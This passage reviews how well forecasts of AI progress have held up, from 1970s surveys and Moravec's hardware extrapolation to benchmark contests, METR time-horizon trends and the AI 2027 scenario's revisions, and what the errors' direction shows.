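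Good and Simon may not have been typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser adds that researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it. He also found Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, but Dreyfus gave no date for human-level AI to compare with the optimists' dates.

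### A collection of dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in a larger sample of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', which suggested that knowing about AI didn't help.

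That second finding came from a spreadsheet error. In 2016 Katja Grace noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, including whether they relied on expert authority. Some people appeared in both groups because they had given different reasons on different occasions. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by profession, the groups did differ. People working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

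Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so no one could tell from the differences between groups who was right. The correction therefore doesn't show that experts predict well.

The sample was also narrow. In a version with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser traced 71% to three sources: the earliest AI scientists (five forecasts), a close group of futurists from the 1990s (18), and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 (23). The people who collected the forecasts had ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews, and might have found quite different predictions if they had belonged to other circles.

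### Moravec's extrapolation from hardware

Unlike Simon, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated from a measured trend, the growth of computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10 trillion calculations a second, and predicted that machines would have humanlike ability when computers reached that speed. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

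The computing power Moravec forecast arrived on time or early. The fastest supercomputers passed 10 trillion calculations a second in the early 2000s and a thousand trillion in 2008, though the largest cost far more than $10 million. By about 2017, a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could do 10 trillion simple calculations a second. But no computer in 2010 had anything like human ability, so his forecast of ability was too early.

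Moravec had assumed that matching the brain's speed would be enough once people had written suitable programs. The methods that eventually worked need far more computing power than that for training. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, released in 2020, which would take about a thousand years at 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec was right that computing power would matter a great deal, but he set the threshold much too low for machines that learn this way.

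### Forecasts of test scores

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests by June 2022. They could use any method.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
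| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecast for MATH, a famous example of people underestimating AI, turned out too low because of one result that Google published in the last days of June. Until then the best published score was 6.9%, so if the contest had ended a week earlier, the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters still underestimated how much a single model could improve the score. Extrapolation would hardly have helped them, because MATH was only a few months old when the contest began and had no trend to extend.

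The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Both groups underestimated progress, but the AI experts came closer. On four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts 24.6%. One question was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

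Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They backtested six methods on 38 language models and chose one that first predicts a future model's Elo rating from its release date, then predicts its test score from that rating. Elo ratings are based on which answers people prefer. In February 2025, they used this method to forecast that at the start of 2026, agents with simple software around the model would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%.

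The actual scores were about 74% and 81%. The first forecast was much too low, and the forecasters had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. The second forecast, 87%, was slightly too high, though the benchmark's faulty tests made that score hard to reach.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar check on their combined index. They fitted a line using only models released before September 2024 and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because companies then began to release reasoning models. Ho and colleagues had deliberately chosen a difficult starting date, just before this change in methods, so the small error is fairly good evidence for extrapolating one year ahead.

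The forecast for the following years was a rise of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On the current ECI scale, that is about 13 points a year, with a range of 11 to 16. The best score rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, a yearly rate close to the top of that range, which means the forecast has so far been a little low again.

But forecasters overestimated test scores for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that these expectations don't have to go together, because someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think human-level AI is far away if they consider the tests a poor guide to it.

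### Extrapolation and judgement on time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best measure for comparing simple extrapolation with expert judgement, because several well-informed people have predicted it. By March 2025, METR had reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024, so anyone could extrapolate from either trend.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to judge whether progress would depart from the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly expanding the training of models by trial and error, which he had thought might produce an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. He then lowered his probability that AI could do all AI research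 by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days over the next two years.

Progress then sped up, and the forecasts Greenblatt made after GPT-5 were too low, although his fast case for 2025 had been too high. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with the 7.5 hours that his rate implies. According to thezvi, he also expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before.

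In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would give a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year. Because recent progress might be faster than that trend, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours.

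The table compares these forecasts with extrapolations from the best model METR had measured at an earlier date. The extrapolation for GPT-5 starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the one for Opus 4.6 starts from GPT-5, and the one for the end of 2026 starts from Opus 4.5.

| Forecast for | Judgement | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 8 hours (Greenblatt's fast case) | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
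| February 2026 | 7.5 hours (from Greenblatt's rate) | 6.4 hours | 10 hours | about 12 hours |
| End of 2026 | 24 hours (Cotra's median) | 18 hours | 47 hours | at least 16 hours by May |

The four-month trend came closest in both cases where a result is available, but this is weak evidence that extrapolation beats judgement. Greenblatt had described eight hours as one possible result of fast progress, not as his best guess. The margin of error for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, includes every forecast in its row. Someone extrapolating in 2025 would also have had to judge whether the recent acceleration would last in order to choose between the two rates, and the seven-month trend was less accurate than Greenblatt's forecast in February 2026.

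Cotra's forecast may never have a clear result, because METR's test became unreliable above 16 hours. She abandoned the forecast because Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time, though it solved only four reliably. She found it implausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. That is a good argument, but the year had barely begun, so she was comparing her forecast with what she now expected, not with what had happened.

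### AI 2027 and its revisions

In 2021, before chatbots were widely used, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, one of the best-known recent AI forecasts. It described the next few years remarkably well, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay by one of his later co-authors. He expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen, according to the essay.

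In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in early 2027, and AI passes human level around the middle of that year. To build the scenario, they extended METR's trend and added their own estimates of how much AI would speed up research.

The AI Futures Project checked the first year of its AI 2027 forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the events predicted for mid-2027 would happen around September 2028, and at 75%, in spring 2028.

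The grade may have been too harsh because of how the AI Futures Project measured AI's help with research. The group wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. It later decided that it had overestimated this help from the start, and that AI in late 2025 was only as useful as the group had thought it was early that year. AI could therefore have improved at the predicted rate from a lower starting point and still appeared to have made no progress. However, Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's own work suggests that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete.

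The group has changed its forecasts several times since. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because in the new model AI speeds up research less before that point. Kokotajlo had already moved his own dates later. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as confirmation that the scenario had never had a sound basis.

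The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. New results from METR had persuaded them that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, not every five and a half. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought automating coding would require from three years to one. A threefold reduction is about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so roughly a third of the change in his date came from his judgement about what a given horizon would mean.

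In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier. METR's report on Anthropic had a much larger effect on the forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted it as evidence that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

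Several simple extrapolations in the update give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also selected the possible futures in its own model in which AI had sped up progress by the amount METR's report implied, and their median date was February 2027. But these futures were at the edge of the model's likely range, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had been wrong. A model that did not predict the acceleration may also be poor at predicting what follows it. METR's estimate is uncertain too, and if Anthropic's pace has risen only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, the earlier forecasts were much less wrong.

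thezvi argued that forecasters should have revised their dates months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar gains. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the next step in the argument, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at nearly everything. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think that it requires data from other fields. METR's report says nothing about whether such data would be a bottleneck, so it should not change their minds.

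All of these revisions are changes of opinion rather than outcomes. Marcus was too quick to treat the move to later dates as a refutation of *AI 2027*, and the subsequent move to earlier dates doesn't confirm it. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also changed. Its median date for "weakly general AI" was around 2027 for much of 2024, but by July 2026 it was August 2028. Nobody can yet say whether that change made the forecast more accurate.

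### Which way the errors went

This history is biased evidence for one conclusion people sometimes draw from it, that forecasters set dates for general ability too early. (The other is that they predict test scores too low.) Until human-level AI arrives, only dates that were too early can turn out wrong. If it has not arrived, a forecast of 1978 has failed, but a forecast of 2150 has not, even if AI reaches that level next year. The failures of Simon, Good and Moravec show that confident short forecasts can be badly wrong, but they cannot show that forecasts in general come too early.

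Forecasters underestimated progress in the contests of 2021 and 2022 but overestimated it in 2025. Their errors seem to follow changes in AI methods. People underestimated scores when large language models suddenly became good at mathematics, and Ho and colleagues' trend line was too low when reasoning models appeared. Some forecasters expected another jump in 2025, which didn't happen, and some of them then expected too little progress in 2026.

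There are also far fewer independent cases than forecasts. Greenblatt, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all used METR's measurements and read one another's work. When METR's results rose faster than expected in early 2026, they all had to revise their forecasts in the same direction. The underestimates for MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad likewise reflect progress in one family of methods. If errors with the same cause are counted as one case, the record contains perhaps five: the optimism of the first AI researchers, Moravec's hardware trend, the rise of large language models, the arrival of reasoning models, and the acceleration of 2026.

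Forecasters did much of the grading themselves. The AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario, and Cotra judged her own prediction. Outsiders also have to make subjective choices. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, predicted human-level AI by 2027. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), one reader judged three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. Another reader could divide the essay into different predictions and get a different score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that the field has too few forecasts with known results and lacks independent checks of its influential models.

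The size of the errors varies with the kind of forecast. Extending a measured series by about a year usually gave a close result, as it did for Ho and colleagues and for the four-month trend in METR's horizons. Moravec's extrapolation of computing power was accurate for decades, but he misjudged how much computing power human-level ability would require. Kokotajlo's change from three years to one shows that forecasters are still guessing at such thresholds.
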